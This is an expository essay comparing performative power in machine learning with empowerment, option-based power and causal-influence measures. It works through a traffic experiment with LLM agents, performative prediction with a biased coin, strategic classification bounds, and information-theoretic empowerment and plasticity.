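# Performative power compared with empowerment, option-based power and causal influence

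## Influence, power and goals as separate ideas

When a navigation service forecasts that a road will be clear, drivers tend to switch to it and make the forecast wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls traffic forecasts self-negating and contrasts them with self-fulfilling ones. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences its own target. The operator of a performative system can change what people do by changing the system's predictions. Performative power, a measure introduced in 2022, is how far such an operator could move people's behaviour with a single action.

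Research on artificial agents uses several similar-sounding measures. Empowerment is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its future. Option-based power is how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. Work on causal models covers how much changing one variable changes another, and when a decision-maker stands to gain from that influence. This raises the questions of whether these quantities measure the same thing, and whether a system can have a great capacity to steer people without any goal that the steering serves.

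A small traffic experiment illustrates both questions. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents, all running on one GPT model, chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and close to 100 if nearly all of them picked the same road. Each round, the agents received a broadcast naming the road that had been emptier in the previous round. With only this tip, they spread out fairly well, and the median travel time was 64 minutes. In other runs, the researchers added a one-sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch. About 96% of the agents then crowded onto one road and stayed there, at 95 minutes a trip. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by being the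 only one to switch, but hardly any switched. Groups of 20 people who read the same tip and warning stayed near an even split and averaged about 62 minutes.

A fixed rule generated these broadcasts by filling in the name of the emptier road. The messages were not selected for their effect on later traffic, yet a single one-sentence broadcast delayed each agent by half an hour.

### Effect, capacity, incentive, goal

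A broadcast can change the traffic even if the broadcaster was not trying to change it, though it is easy to infer the intention from the effect.

An *effect* is a change that a system's output actually causes, here about 30 extra minutes of travel. A *capacity* is what the system could cause, whether or not it does, and *steering capacity* is the capacity to change what people do. An operator who could send either message but always sent the bare tip would have the capacity to add those 30 minutes without ever adding any. Capacity depends on the *action set* (the messages, rankings or predictors we assume the system can deploy) and on the audience. In groups of 20 agents, replacing numerical travel-time reports with the tip and warning raised the mean trip from 73 to 96 minutes. In groups of 20 people, the means were 62.0 and 61.8 minutes, but Ezaki and colleagues ran only six human groups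 per message and warn that this is too few to establish that the two messages have equal effects.

A system has an *incentive* to cause an effect when that effect would improve its score on its objective. Suppose somebody paid the broadcaster for accurate forecasts of how many drivers would take each road. The share of agents taking the named road varied noticeably from round to round under the bare tip, but stayed near 4% under the warning, which would make it almost trivial to forecast. The broadcaster would therefore earn more by sending the warning and jamming the road.

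A system's *goal*, as used here, is an outcome that its outputs are selected to produce, whether by a designer, a training process or the system's own planning. If the broadcaster tried both messages and kept whichever earned more, it would be sending the warning because the warning makes traffic predictable, and predictable traffic would be its goal. Formal tests for having a goal are more elaborate, but this definition is enough to distinguish a goal from an incentive that has not yet affected which outputs are selected.

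The purpose behind a system's effect may also belong to someone else. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that forecast which discharged patients will soon return and then intervene to keep them out, because they want the forecast to be wrong. It compares this with models that forecast death, where a bad prognosis can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death. Both forecasts change the outcome, but only the readmission model was deployed for that purpose.

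### Power to and power over

Political philosophers have debated related questions for much longer. Some treat power as power *to* do something, as Thomas Hobbes did when he defined it as a person's present means to some future good. Others treat it as power *over* someone, as Max Weber did when he defined it as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will despite resistance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), writers on power over others have tended to define power by its exercise, whereas Peter Morriss and, in his later work, Steven Lukes treat it as a disposition that its holder may never use. The distinction between power to and power over need not match the one between disposition and exercise. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) argues that an agent's social power is fundamentally a capacity to bring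 about outcomes, and that power over others is only one form of it.

Whether a system needs goals to have power depends on how power is defined. A system without anything like a will has no power if power means the ability to carry out one's will, but it may have some if power means a capacity to bring about outcomes. Philosophers also disagree about whether power requires intentional action. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues that some power does not require it, against Brian Barry's objection that people aren't powerful just because the outcomes they desire come about without any intervention. Barry's objection doesn't apply to the traffic broadcast, because the broadcaster does intervene and cause the jam, but without desiring it.

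An early attempt to put a number on power comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, published in 1957. Dahl contrasts a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right, as they were doing anyway, with a policeman who makes traffic turn when it would have gone straight ahead. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because they do something they would not otherwise have done. The amount of power is then a difference of two probabilities,

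$$M = p_1 - p_2,$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the response if the actor does a certain thing and $p_2$ the probability if the actor does not. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power in this matter is 0.98. $M$ can be negative, as with a father whose request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming. The warning in the traffic experiment works the same way. It cut the average share of agents taking the named road from 54% to 4%, which gives $M = -0.50$. Dahl meant the concept for relations among people, but the arithmetic carries over, and he says outright that $M$ is independent of the actor's intent.

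Dahl was much less hopeful about ranking actors by power. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought there was no valid way to say which power was greater, because the cases differ in the type of response, the number of people and the change in probability, and no common scale combines the three. Any single-number measure of steering depends on how they are weighted, so two careful measures could rank the same pair of systems differently without either being wrong.

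### Notation for causes, decisions and information

Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation, so $M$ compares ordinary conditional probabilities, which can be misleading. For example, if drivers open a navigation app mostly when the roads look bad, trips with the app will be slow on average, even if the app shortens every one of them.

Statisticians handle this with *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen to a given person under a given action, including actions nobody takes. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, write

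$$z_f(u)$$

for the data that person $u$ would produce if a firm took action $f$. Nobody can observe the same person under two actions at the same moment, so researchers estimate average differences, ideally by assigning the actions at random. They also point out that estimating these differences does not require knowing the firm's objective or whether it achieves it. An *intervention* is the same idea in the language of causal models. One sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes, and writes

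$$P(Y = y \mid do(X = x))$$

for the resulting probability of $y$. In the app example this is the distribution of travel times if someone made a random half of drivers use the app.

Agent research mostly works with *Markov decision processes*. An agent finds itself in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a number called the reward, $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's problem is to find a policy that makes the expected total reward large, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

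$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The remaining tools measure information. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits, and *mutual information* is how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, once one learns another variable:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

A choice between two equally likely roads has an entropy of one bit. If a fair coin decides whether the GPT agents receive the bare tip or the tip with its warning, and the average shares taking the named road are 54% and 4% respectively, then whether a randomly chosen agent takes that road has an entropy of about 0.87 bits. This falls to 0.62 bits once we know the message, so the mutual information between the message and the choice is about 0.25 bits. Mutual information is unsigned, so it would be the same if the warning had drawn agents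 to the named road as strongly as it drove them away.

### Stable and optimal predictors

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that a forecast can influence an outcome and still predict it correctly. Suppose a forecaster announces that a share $\hat y$ of drivers will take a certain road, and the share that then takes it is $R(\hat y) = 0.8 - 0.6\hat y$. If the forecaster announces 70%, only 38% take the road, but if the forecaster announces 50%, 50% do. At least one forecast comes true after publication whenever the response function $R$ is continuous.

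Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, carried this over to machine learning. In ordinary supervised learning, one picks model parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss (the penalty for error) on a fixed distribution of data. In their framework, the data depend on the model. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution that results from deploying the predictor with parameters $\theta$, which amounts to an intervention that sets the model to $\theta$. A predictor's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

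$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is a special case of a Markov decision process, with models as the actions and the risk in place of the reward. The case is very simple because the data depend only on the current model, not on those deployed earlier. Real audiences can break that assumption. When Ezaki and colleagues grouped ten people with ten agents and gave them all the tip and warning, the people took the named road 64% of the time in the first few rounds and 87% in the last ten. They had apparently adapted to the agents repeatedly leaving that road empty.

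Two different predictors now have a claim to be the best. A *performatively stable* predictor has the lowest loss on the data it induces, so retraining on those data returns the same predictor. A *performatively optimal* predictor has the lowest performative risk of all, once every candidate answers for its own effects:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{PR}(\theta).$$

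Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, though the equal odds don't affect the results. The forecaster announces a probability of heads of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so the announcement is partly self-fulfilling, with strength $\varepsilon$. The loss is the squared error. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, coins with $X = +1$ have the following figures.

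| Predictor | $\theta$ | Announced chance of heads | Actual chance after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted as if forecasts had no effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, but the optimal forecast has a lower loss despite being wrong by nearly seven percentage points. This is because announcing 83% moves the coin's odds further from even, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

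Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts to show where the gain comes from. Starting from data produced by an existing model $\phi$,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ is the average loss of $\theta$ on those data. They call lowering this term *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss from moving the data, and they call lowering it *steering*. Take $\phi$ to be the stable predictor of the coin. On its data, the optimal predictor looks worse, with a loss of 0.194 against 0.188. Deploying it shifts the coin and takes 0.011 off that loss, which more than makes up the difference.

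So an operator at the stable point who cares only about accuracy has an incentive to steer, but cannot act on it by retraining. Starting from a forecast of even odds for every coin, repeated retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.20, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the incoming data match the model and do not reveal that a better one exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point whenever the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not shift too sharply with the model. To reach 0.33, the operator would have to model the distribution map, or deploy several predictors and keep the one with the lowest loss afterwards. That predictor would have the lowest loss partly because of its effect on the coin.

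## Performative power as the distance a system can move a population

The forecaster who announces 83% lowers the loss by moving the coin. How much an operator can gain this way depends on how far the data will move, and in 2022 Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of that distance. They had antitrust regulators in mind, who usually gauge a firm's power from its prices or its market share. Neither is much help with a free video service that has viewers on one side, creators on another and advertisers paying for both. Hardt and colleagues instead ask how much people's behaviour would change if the firm changed its algorithm:

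$$P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \bar{d}(f), \qquad \bar{d}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

In the formula, let $z(u)$ be the hours per week that viewer $u$ now spends on radical videos, and $z_f(u)$ the hours $u$ would spend if the platform took action $f$, such as deploying a new ranking model. The distance between them is the absolute difference in hours. The expectation averages over chance, since the same viewer may watch more in one week than in another. Averaging over all $n$ viewers then gives $\bar{d}(f)$, the average shift that action $f$ would cause. The supremum is the largest average shift that any action in the set $\mathcal{F}$ would cause (or the value that the averages approach, if no single action reaches it). If the platform could deploy three rankings, which would shift viewers by an average of 0, 1 and 4 hours, its performative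 power is 4 hours, even if it never deploys any of them.

Shifts in opposite directions do not cancel. A ranking that adds 4 hours for half the viewers and takes 4 hours from the other half leaves average viewing unchanged, but still counts as a 4-hour effect. The measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on a firm's power, because power is the supremum over all its possible actions. Each action is a deployment at a fixed moment, so the definition leaves out changes that build up slowly over many updates.

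The formula for performative power does not include the firm's goals, so the firm need not benefit from the effects it can have on users. A platform whose only possible effect on viewers was to drive them away from its own advertisements would still have performative power. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes performative power more narrowly, as an institution's ability to steer users "in directions that benefit the institution".

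### What the investigator has to choose

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) calls performative power "a family of definitions" because its value is undefined until someone specifies the population, the distance, the action set and the reference state.

On a video platform, the participants could be viewers, with watch time as their data, or creators, with the length and type of their videos as data. A platform might have a lot of power over one group and little over the other. The size of the population also matters. If a navigation app can shift its users' journeys by 30 minutes on average, but only a tenth of the city's drivers use it, its power over all drivers may be as low as 3 minutes. The distance can also be chosen to measure different effects. For creators, it could measure what a change in their videos costs them or how much that change harms viewers.

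Performative power is measured from what people are doing now. A platform that can set average viewing anywhere between 0 and 10 hours has a power of 5 hours if everybody now watches 5 hours, and 10 hours if everybody now watches none. Two platforms with the same range of control can therefore get different scores because their users currently behave differently.

The choice of action set is probably the most open to dispute. Adding an action cannot lower the supremum, so an investigator who includes absurd actions, such as replacing the home page with a blank screen, can make almost any popular service look powerful. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept to modest changes that a search engine could plausibly make, such as swapping the top two results.

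### A test on pure noise

Suppose every participant tosses a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, and the firm's only action has no influence on the coins. The firm's performative power should be zero. But if the toss under the current system and the toss under the action are independent, they differ half the time, so the formula gives an average distance of 1/2. Hardt and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definition.

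The distance would be zero if an action with no influence left each coin exactly as it would have fallen anyway. No experiment can settle whether it does, because we observe only one of the two outcomes for each person. As *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) explains, even random assignment does not reveal how the outcomes pair up within individuals. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, prove the tightest possible limits on quantities that depend on this pairing. Under their result, the distance for the coins can be anything from 0, if the two tosses always match, to 1, if they are always opposite.

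The problem disappears if each participant's data point is a probability distribution instead of a single outcome. Both coins then have the same data point, 50% heads, and the distance between them is zero. Hardt and colleagues use distributions in this way when they analyse how platforms arrange content, where $z(u)$ lists the probabilities that viewer $u$ consumes each item. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues keep raw clicks as the data, but they estimate only the difference between average click rates, which noise does not inflate. When they moved Google's top result down one place, its click rate fell from 43% to 24%. The raw distance is therefore at least 0.19, but it could be as high as 0.67, depending on how clicks under the two arrangements are paired.

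A score based on distributions can miss real changes. Suppose each driver picks one of two roads at random, and an app sends everybody down the road they would not have picked. Every trip changes, but each driver's odds are still even, so the score is zero. For most purposes this seems a much smaller problem than giving a high score to an action that does nothing.

### How much steering can gain

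Hardt and colleagues use the measure to put a limit on what a firm can gain from steering. They distinguish two ways of choosing a model. *Ex-ante optimisation* is ordinary supervised learning, in which the firm picks the model $\theta_{SL}$ with the lowest loss on data collected under some past model $\phi$. *Ex-post optimisation* picks the performatively optimal model $\theta_{PO}$. The same distinction applies if the firm cares about profit instead of accuracy.

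Their Proposition 1 states that

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{SL}) \le \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{PO}) + 4LP,$$

where $L$ is the *Lipschitz constant* of the loss, meaning the most that the loss can change per unit of distance in the data. If $P$ is small, supervised learning does nearly as well as the best possible steering.

The proof uses the *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions, which is the smallest average distance one has to move data points to turn one distribution into the other. Moving every participant from $z(u)$ to $z_\theta(u)$ is one way to turn the current distribution into $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and it takes an average distance of at most $P$. Every reachable distribution therefore lies within $P$ of the current one, and any two lie within $2P$ of each other. If the data move by $2P$ while the model stays fixed, its average loss changes by at most $2LP$. This gives

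$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{SL}) \le \mathrm{Risk}(\theta_{SL}, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + 2LP \le \mathrm{Risk}(\theta_{PO}, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + 2LP \le \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{PO}) + 4LP.$$

The middle inequality holds because no model has a lower loss than $\theta_{SL}$ on the old data, and each of the other two accounts for one shift in the data. The argument still works when each participant's data point is a distribution, as long as the distance between two such points is again the Wasserstein distance.

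The bound can be very loose, as in the biased coin example. Suppose the forecaster is at the stable point and can announce anything from 50% to 100% for coins with $X = +1$, and the mirror image for the rest. The true chance of heads is now 75% and can move anywhere between 70% and 80%, so $P = 0.05$. Turning a coin from tails to heads changes the squared error by at most 1, so $L = 1$. By the proposition, steering can then lower the loss by at most 0.2, but it actually lowers the loss by only about 0.004.

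A firm with low performative power cannot gain much from steering people, but high power does not guarantee any gain, because the firm might be able to move people a long way without making them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with no performative power to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. A firm without this power can only fit its model to people as they are.

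The gain can also grow while the power stays the same. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues model an institution that shows people one model and uses another, such as a bank that publishes a simple credit score but decides on loans with a private one. A forecaster who could do this with the coin would announce 100%, which raises the chance of heads to 80%, and privately predict 80%. The loss would be 0.160, compared with 0.183 for the best single forecast, even though the forecaster can't move the chance of heads any further than before.

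Splitting the audience between firms reduces each firm's power. Hardt and colleagues consider an idealised market in which $C$ firms share the same loss and each participant picks one of them at random. Each firm then has at most $1/C$ of a monopolist's power, and as $C$ grows, the equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point. In the coin example, a single forecaster announces 83%, each of two competitors announces 79%, and each of ten announces 76%. The announced figure approaches 75% as the number of competitors grows. If the firms colluded, they would announce 83% again.

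### When people adapt to the rule

To see how power varies with market conditions, Hardt and colleagues turn to *strategic classification*, a standard model in which a firm accepts or rejects people based on their features, and people change those features in order to get in. Acceptance is worth $\gamma$ to each person and the best alternative is worth $\beta$, which leaves a surplus of $\Delta\gamma = \max(0, \gamma - \beta)$. People pay the smallest cost that will get them accepted, as long as it is no more than $\Delta\gamma$, and otherwise they stay as they were. No rule can therefore move anybody further than $\Delta\gamma$, in cost, from where they started, and it follows that

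$$P \le 2L\,\Delta\gamma,$$

where $L$ is now the largest ratio of distance to cost. The factor of 2 is there because people may already have adapted to the current rule. Suppose promotion on a video platform is worth 10 hours of extra work a week to each creator, and the investigator measures distance in hours too. A new ranking could lead a creator who now spends 10 hours making her videos longer to drop that and spend 10 hours on publishing more of them, a total shift of 20. If creators had an alternative that was just as good, the surplus would be zero and so would the platform's power.

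A single rule for everyone usually falls well short of this limit. Suppose three loan applicants who haven't yet adapted have scores of 0, 5 and 10, and each would raise their score by at most 4 points to get a loan. A common threshold of 9 moves the middle applicant by 4 points, but the top one already clears it and the bottom one is too far below it to try. No common threshold moves more than one of them, so $P$ is 4/3. If the lender can set separate thresholds of 4, 9 and 14, all three move by 4 points, and $P$ triples to 4.

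Proposition 5 generalizes this. If a firm can identify each person and apply any rule it likes to each, its performative power equals the furthest distance each person is willing to go, averaged over the population, and this is the most that any firm in the model can have.

Competition can reduce performative power to zero. In Proposition 7, two firms offer identical services, people join whichever has the lower threshold, and a firm earns as much from a good applicant as it loses on a bad one. At equilibrium, both firms break even. If one raises its threshold, its applicants go to the rival and keep the features they already had. If it lowers its threshold, it attracts everybody but loses money. Hardt and colleagues count only thresholds that do not lose money as available actions, so neither firm can change anybody's features, and $P = 0$ for both.

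This result depends heavily on the action set. A firm whose investors would cover its losses could lower its threshold, and many applicants would then stop making the extra effort, so its power would be positive. The firm's objective does not appear in the formula, but it affects the result here because it determines which actions count. The firms still influence applicants even when each firm's power is zero. Applicants work to reach the common threshold, and the two firms could move them by raising it together.

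### The same power used in two ways

Hardt and colleagues also give an example in which a firm can either learn or steer using the same set of thresholds. Suppose the chance that an applicant is qualified rises with their original score and passes 50% at a score of 60. Applicants will add up to 10 points to get in, without becoming more qualified. A firm that learns from unadjusted scores sets its threshold at 60, so everyone who started at 50 or above gets in, including many who are probably unqualified. A firm that steers allows for the added points and sets its threshold at 70, so it admits only those who started at 60 or above, who are the applicants it wants. In general, the steering firm's threshold is higher by $\Delta\gamma$.

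Both firms have the same applicants and the same thresholds to choose from, so they have the same performative power. They may also move people equally far. If original scores are spread evenly between 50 and 70, everyone in the 50s moves up to 60 under the lower threshold, and everyone in the 60s moves up to 70 under the higher one. Either way, those who move gain 5 points on average. An observer who measured only total movement could not tell which firm chose its threshold because of how applicants would react.

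The higher threshold leaves some applicants worse off, however. Someone who started at 60 is accepted without any effort under the lower threshold. Under the higher one, she puts in 10 points' worth of effort for a loan that is worth 10 points to her, so she ends up no better off than if she had never applied. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) show that the social burden, roughly the effort qualified people need to make to be accepted, never falls as the threshold rises.

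The example may overstate the burden steering places on people, because it assumes everybody calculates perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan et al., 2021) proves that the best threshold under this assumption imposes at least as much burden as the best threshold under a broad class of other behavioural models.

### Power and harm

Performative power measures how far a platform can move its users, regardless of direction, so a platform that could cut radical viewing by 4 hours a week gets the same score as one that could raise it by 4. This makes it a less direct sign of harm than power over prices in a textbook market, where a higher price helps the seller and hurts every buyer. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat power and harm as distinct, and propose using a high score to flag markets for further investigation.

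To draw conclusions about harm, an investigator would need data on something people care about, a distance that tracks their welfare, and a set of actions the firm actually takes. Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, two of the measure's three inventors, add that whether a firm uses its power for good or ill depends largely on how well its incentives match its users' interests.

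## Empowerment as the information an agent's actions can carry

Performative power is measured in whatever unit the investigator chooses for distance, such as hours of viewing or minutes of travel. Empowerment is measured in bits and describes how much an agent's future can depend on its actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced it because they wanted a utility function for animals and robots that nobody would have to redesign for each new task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because they would be prepared if they needed it. Similarly, an agent that can reach many different futures is prepared for many tasks, including ones it does not have yet.

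To define empowerment, treat the agent's actions as messages sent down a noisy line, where the world is the line and a later state is what arrives. The most information that such a line can carry is its *channel capacity*, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to the later state:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $S'$ is the state after the last action. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the possible sequences. The channel consists of interventional probabilities, so a correlation from a common cause does not count.

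In the original version, $S'$ is what the agent's own sensors register, so influence the agent cannot perceive does not count. A traffic broadcaster that could not observe the roads would have zero empowerment, even if its broadcasts caused traffic jams. Later work often defines $S'$ as the state of the world instead.

If every action sequence has one certain outcome, knowing $A$ removes all uncertainty about $S'$, so the mutual information equals the entropy of $S'$. That entropy is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. For example, an agent on a grid can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. From an open square it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits. Two steps in the open allow 25 action sequences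 but only 13 destinations, or 3.70 bits, because different sequences can end in the same place, as north then east and east then north do.

Noise lowers empowerment by making the outcomes of different actions overlap. In the traffic experiment, a message picked by a fair coin carries 0.250 bits about a given agent's choice of road. The best mix sends the bare tip about 44% of the time and carries 0.253 bits, which is the broadcaster's empowerment over that choice. If the outcome is instead the traffic on the whole road, empowerment should be much closer to one bit, because the two messages produce crowds that are easy to tell apart.

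Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its situation. Suppose that flipping a switch up turns the lamp on in half of all houses and off in the other half. The switch carries one bit to the lamp in any one house, but it carries no information for an agent that cannot tell which kind of house it is in, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whichever way the agent flips the switch.

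### Why the definition takes a maximum

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Assuming that it takes them all equally often makes the computation easier but can understate how much choice the agent has, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) show in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. Under uniform choice the agent nearly always lands in state 1, so its action resolves very little uncertainty and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The capacity is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or exactly one bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes.

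The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the standard method for finding the maximum. It starts from uniform probabilities and repeatedly shifts weight towards actions with unusual outcomes. At each step it multiplies each action's probability by $e^{d(a)}$, where $d(a)$ measures how far the outcomes of action $a$ differ from the current mix, and then rescales. In the example, it multiplies the probability of each of the 99 equivalent actions by $1/0.99$ and that of the odd one by $1/0.01$. This gives the 99 actions a combined weight of 1 and the odd one a weight of 1, so after rescaling each state comes up half the time, and the algorithm reaches the maximum in a single step.

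Longer horizons make the shortcut worse. Jung and colleagues describe a small world with two actions and a trap state the agent can never leave. From one of the other states, the two actions lead to different states. The uniform measure for that state, expressed as an effective number of outcomes, falls from 2 over one step to 1.14 over five, because many of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap. The capacity stays at 2 throughout, since the agent can avoid the sequences that waste its options.

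### A score that needs no goal

In the 100-action example, the maximising distribution assigns the odd action a probability of one half, but this does not predict how often the agent will take it. The agent's empowerment would be the same even if it never took that action. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximiser "a device for scoring the state". The calculation uses the available actions and their effects, not the agent's goals, so two agents with opposite goals but the same body, in the same place, have the same empowerment.

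Designers can still make empowerment a goal by building an agent that heads for states where it is high. The agent's behaviour can then seem to serve some other purpose. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. It was higher around a waiting passenger, and around the destination once the passenger was in the car, because picking up or dropping off has an effect there. A taxi given the task of delivering passengers would head for the same places, but nobody had specified that task. Salge and colleagues point out that an empowerment-maximising agent will not seek out the state a designer wants if that state is not a highly empowered one.

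### Feedback

The definition so far assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Most agents react to what they see, and when they do, ordinary mutual information no longer isolates their influence. For example, suppose an agent watches a fair coin being tossed and, each round, repeats the previous result. Over ten rounds its actions share nine bits with the tosses, yet it has no effect on the coin.

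*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. If the agent acts first in each round and then observes, the flow from its actions to its observations is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures the information that the actions so far provide about the latest observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. For the agent watching the coin, every term is zero. The flow from observations to actions has the same form with the roles reversed, and comes to nine bits. In general, the two flows add up to the total mutual information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) adopts Philippe Capdepuy's definition of empowerment as the maximum, over policies that may react to observations, of the directed information from actions to observations.

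Taking the maximum is again important. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, someone who pursues a known goal by a deterministic policy generates no directed information, because anyone who knows what the person has seen can work out what they will do. The traffic broadcasts likewise carried zero bits in this sense, even when they jammed the road, because a fixed rule derived them from past traffic. We can see the broadcaster's influence only by considering the other messages it could have sent.

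### Plasticity and its mirror

Abel and colleagues use the same tools to measure how much an agent's observations can influence its actions, which they call *plasticity*. They wanted a precise, simple definition that added no assumptions about the agent or its environment and worked for any stretch of time. They also required that plasticity never be negative, that it be zero for agents whose actions don't depend on what they observe, and that it increase with the influence of observations on actions. They acknowledge that other definitions could also meet these requirements.

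Ordinary directed information covers only periods that start at the beginning, so they generalise it to arbitrary windows. For observations in rounds $a$ to $b$ and actions in rounds $c$ to $d$, it becomes

$$I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d}) = \sum_{t=c}^{d} I(W_t; A_t \mid H_t).$$

$W_t$ contains the observations in the window that the agent receives before it takes action $A_t$, and $H_t$ contains the observations from before the window and all actions before $A_t$. Each term is the information $W_t$ provides about $A_t$ beyond what $H_t$ already provides. An agent's plasticity is the maximum sum of these terms over a stated set of environments.

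Their main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. The proof relies on the symmetry between agent and environment. An agent is a rule that maps the history so far to probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that maps it to probabilities for the next observation, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns each into the other. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Bob's plasticity is Alice's empowerment. Similarly, a recommender's empowerment over a viewer is how much the viewer's choices respond to its recommendations.

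This equality holds for one particular agent in one particular environment, so it concerns the information that actually flows between them. Abel and colleagues find that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, and defend this on the grounds that such an environment could not have unfolded differently. This is a serious drawback for measuring steering. A recommender with a fixed deterministic rule would score zero even if a different rule would have led people to watch completely different things. The score becomes positive only if something varies, such as when the operator assigns rules at random.

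Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's own plasticity and empowerment compete. Over a shared window of $n$ steps, the two flows add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, which cannot exceed what either sequence can hold:

$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le n \min(\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|, \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. With two of each, ten steps leave at most ten bits to divide between influencing and being influenced. They picture a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the lever does nothing and a coin flip decides the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end the lever decides everything, and the light can tell the mouse nothing new. The rooms in between mix the two.

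The trade-off applies only at the limit, so an agent well below it can increase both. It also applies only within the same time window, so an agent could spend one period mostly learning from people and the next mostly influencing them.

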